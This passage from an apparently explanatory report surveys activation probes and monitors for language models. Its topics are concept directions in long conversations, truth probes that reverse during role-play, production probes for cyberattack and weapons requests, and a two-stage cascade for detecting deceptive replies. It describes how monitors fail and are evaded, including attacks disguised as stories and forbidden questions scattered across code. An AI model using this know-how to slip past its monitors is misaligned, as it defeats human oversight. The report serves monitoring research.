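Researchers usually extract a vector from short texts, and it may stop working partway through a long conversation. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, tested how long a signal lasts. They used hospital discharge reports that medical coders had labelled with diagnoses. They grouped the diagnoses into 17 categories, such as circulatory and respiratory diseases, and computed a direction for each. The method resembles the difference of means, but it averages sparse autoencoder features and converts the result back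 into a direction in activation space.

They had each of 11 open-weight models continue or assess a patient's report 170 times, for up to 2,000 tokens each time. At every token, they subtracted the average score over all 17 categories from the score for the patient's own category. The average difference was positive at every position in every model. In Qwen3.5-27B, the effect size stayed near 0.5 from the 100th token to the 2,000th.

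An effect of 0.5 is much easier to see across 170 replies than in one. If 0.5 is the average difference divided by the standard deviation, and the differences follow a bell curve, the difference at any given position would be positive in about 69% of the replies. The replies also stayed on the same patient throughout, so the experiment couldn't show whether the score falls when the subject changes.

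The scores were somewhat related to the quality of the text. A surgeon in training and a medical student compared pairs of Qwen's answers to musculoskeletal questions, without knowing which instructions the model had received. They preferred the answer with the higher average score 56% of the time, which could be chance. In the quarter of pairs with the largest difference in score, they preferred the higher-scoring answer 76% of the time.

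Directions for truth are less stable. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with both possible answers and recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". They trained a logistic regression on these activations to separate true answers from false ones. Then they placed the same kind of question at the end of a conversation.

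The researchers began with a simple case, in which the user announces that it is opposite day and the model gives two false answers. The direction reversed, so that false answers scored higher than true ones. Because the direction might only have represented which answer the model was supposed to give, the researchers added opposite-day examples to the training data to find a direction that worked in both ordinary and opposite-day conversations.

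Even the improved direction reversed in other conversations, including one about whether the model is conscious and one in which the model played a spiritual guide and eventually called itself a god. By the end, false answers to questions about the topic of the conversation scored higher than true ones. Scores for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same. Most of these conversations were scripts that Gemma had not written, but a real conversation with Gemma gave similar results. In a scripted argument between two models about consciousness, the scores swung back and forth as the model took each side.

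Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play, because the scores depend on the part the model is playing and change back easily. Science-fiction stories on similar themes, which the model had supposedly written at the user's request, had much less effect. The 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma hardly changed, and the 12-billion version changed somewhat less than the largest one. Steering sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. The researchers note that they tested only a few conversations and concepts, and that asking the test question may itself have altered the model's role.

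This is separate from the reversal between layers that Yang and colleagues found within a single forward pass when they told a model to lie. They also saw that reversal when the model played a salesman with a reason to exaggerate but no instruction to lie. A truth vector can thus fail because the researcher reads it at the wrong layer, or because the conversation has given the model a new role.

The medical directions and the truth directions probably behave differently because a report about a heart patient is about the heart whatever role the model plays, while which answer counts as correct can depend on the role. An operator could therefore trust a long-running monitor for a subject, such as medicine, more than one for honesty.

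Asking the model directly doesn't avoid the problem. Gemma's accuracy on questions about consciousness fell from 86% without a conversation to 36% after one, counting "no" as correct for questions such as whether it has subjective experiences. On questions about the spiritual conversation, accuracy fell from 78% to zero.

### Probes on real traffic

A monitor scores every token, but those scores must be combined into one decision about the whole text. Averaging them works badly when only a small part of the text matters. If a harmful request takes up 500 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, it carries only 1/1,800 of the weight in the average. Using the highest score avoids this, but then any single harmless token that scores high can cause a false alarm.

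Google ran into this problem when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations with language models instructed to classify the same requests. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. They scored only the user's prompt, but software that scores replies has to combine scores in the same way.

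The table shows error rates in per cent. "Long" prompts contain whole collections of computer code and are up to about a million tokens long.

| Classifier | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | Missed attacks, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 63.32 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01 | 13.55 | 11.37 | 1.73 | 5.41 |
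| Selected probe | 0.7 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 26.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 13.51 |

The average missed almost every attack in a long prompt. The second probe combines each token's score with the scores of the tokens just before it and takes the highest result. It found nearly all the long attacks but raised false alarms on more than an eighth of harmless long prompts. It also flagged 75% of harmless conversations about computer security.

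The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests passes each activation through a small neural network, computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens, and takes the highest average. It learns the weights only from short prompts, an advantage because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. The probe's overall accuracy was close to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but neither was secure against deliberate evasion. When another model disguised the attacks as part of a story, the probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

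The best way to combine token scores depends on the concept. When McKenzie and colleagues tried to detect high-stakes conversations, they got the best results from plain and weighted averages over all tokens, and consistently poor results from the last token alone. The stakes of a conversation often depend on its whole context, whereas a request for an attack may occupy one sentence.

Reading the reply can reveal things that a prompt hides. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's defences against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some attackers scattered the words of a forbidden question across a computer program and asked the model to reassemble and answer it. This got past a filter that read only prompts, but the question became easier to recognise once the model began to reply.

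Anthropic therefore replaced the filter with a language model that reads the prompt together with the reply as it is written. Attackers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older system. The rate roughly halved, though two cases are too few for a precise estimate. The new classifier needed about 50% more computation, so Anthropic looked for something that needed less to put in front of it.

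### Asking only when the score is high

An operator can also apply the two-stage approach of McKenzie and colleagues token by token, asking a question only when the score rises. Anthropic first tried two stages with two language models. The smaller model, about a third the size of the larger, read every exchange and passed about 10% of them to the larger one. If the larger model uses 3 units of compute per exchange and the smaller one uses 1, the average is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units. The smaller model accounts for 77% of that, so reducing the larger model's compute would have saved little.

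Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the smaller model with a linear probe, trained on scores averaged over several consecutive tokens so that a single odd token couldn't trigger it. For the exchanges it flagged, they combined a probe with a separate classifier. The complete system used less than a fortieth of the computation of the single large classifier. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. People spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system, and none found a method that made it answer all eight forbidden questions in as much detail as an undefended model would.

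Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. The system accepts requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the higher one, and sends the rest to a language model. When the researchers sent about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error rate was lower than with the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide.

Suppose an operator uses this arrangement to look for deception in 100,000 replies, of which 100 are deceptive. The probe catches 90% of deceptive replies and raises a false alarm on 5% of honest ones. The question catches 90% and raises a false alarm on 1%. If the two make their mistakes independently, the results are:

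| Method | Replies that get the question | Deceptive replies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0 | 90 | 4,995 |
| Question alone | 100,000 | 90 | 999 |
| Probe, then question | 5,085 | 81 | 50 |

The combination applies the question to 5% of the replies and removes 95% of the false alarms that the question alone would raise. But it misses nine more deceptive replies, because the question is applied only to replies that the probe flags. The operator can recover some of these by lowering the probe's threshold, which requires asking the question more often but adds few false alarms.

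LAT could supply both stages. A vector from a function template would score every token, and a rise in the score would trigger a concept template. The concept template needs a separate model call, but it would run rarely enough to be practical. Google and Anthropic used trained probes and language models instead, so their results don't show how well LAT would work. The honesty detector also responds to talk about lying, but that would matter less here because a false alarm would only trigger the second stage.

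The calculation depends on the two stages making different mistakes, but a conversation that changes the model's role could cause errors in both. If the operator adds the question to the live conversation, the model may answer it in the same role. Presenting the conversation as a transcript for the model to assess might help. Lampinen and colleagues found that explicit fiction changed the scores much less than conversations did, but they didn't test transcripts.
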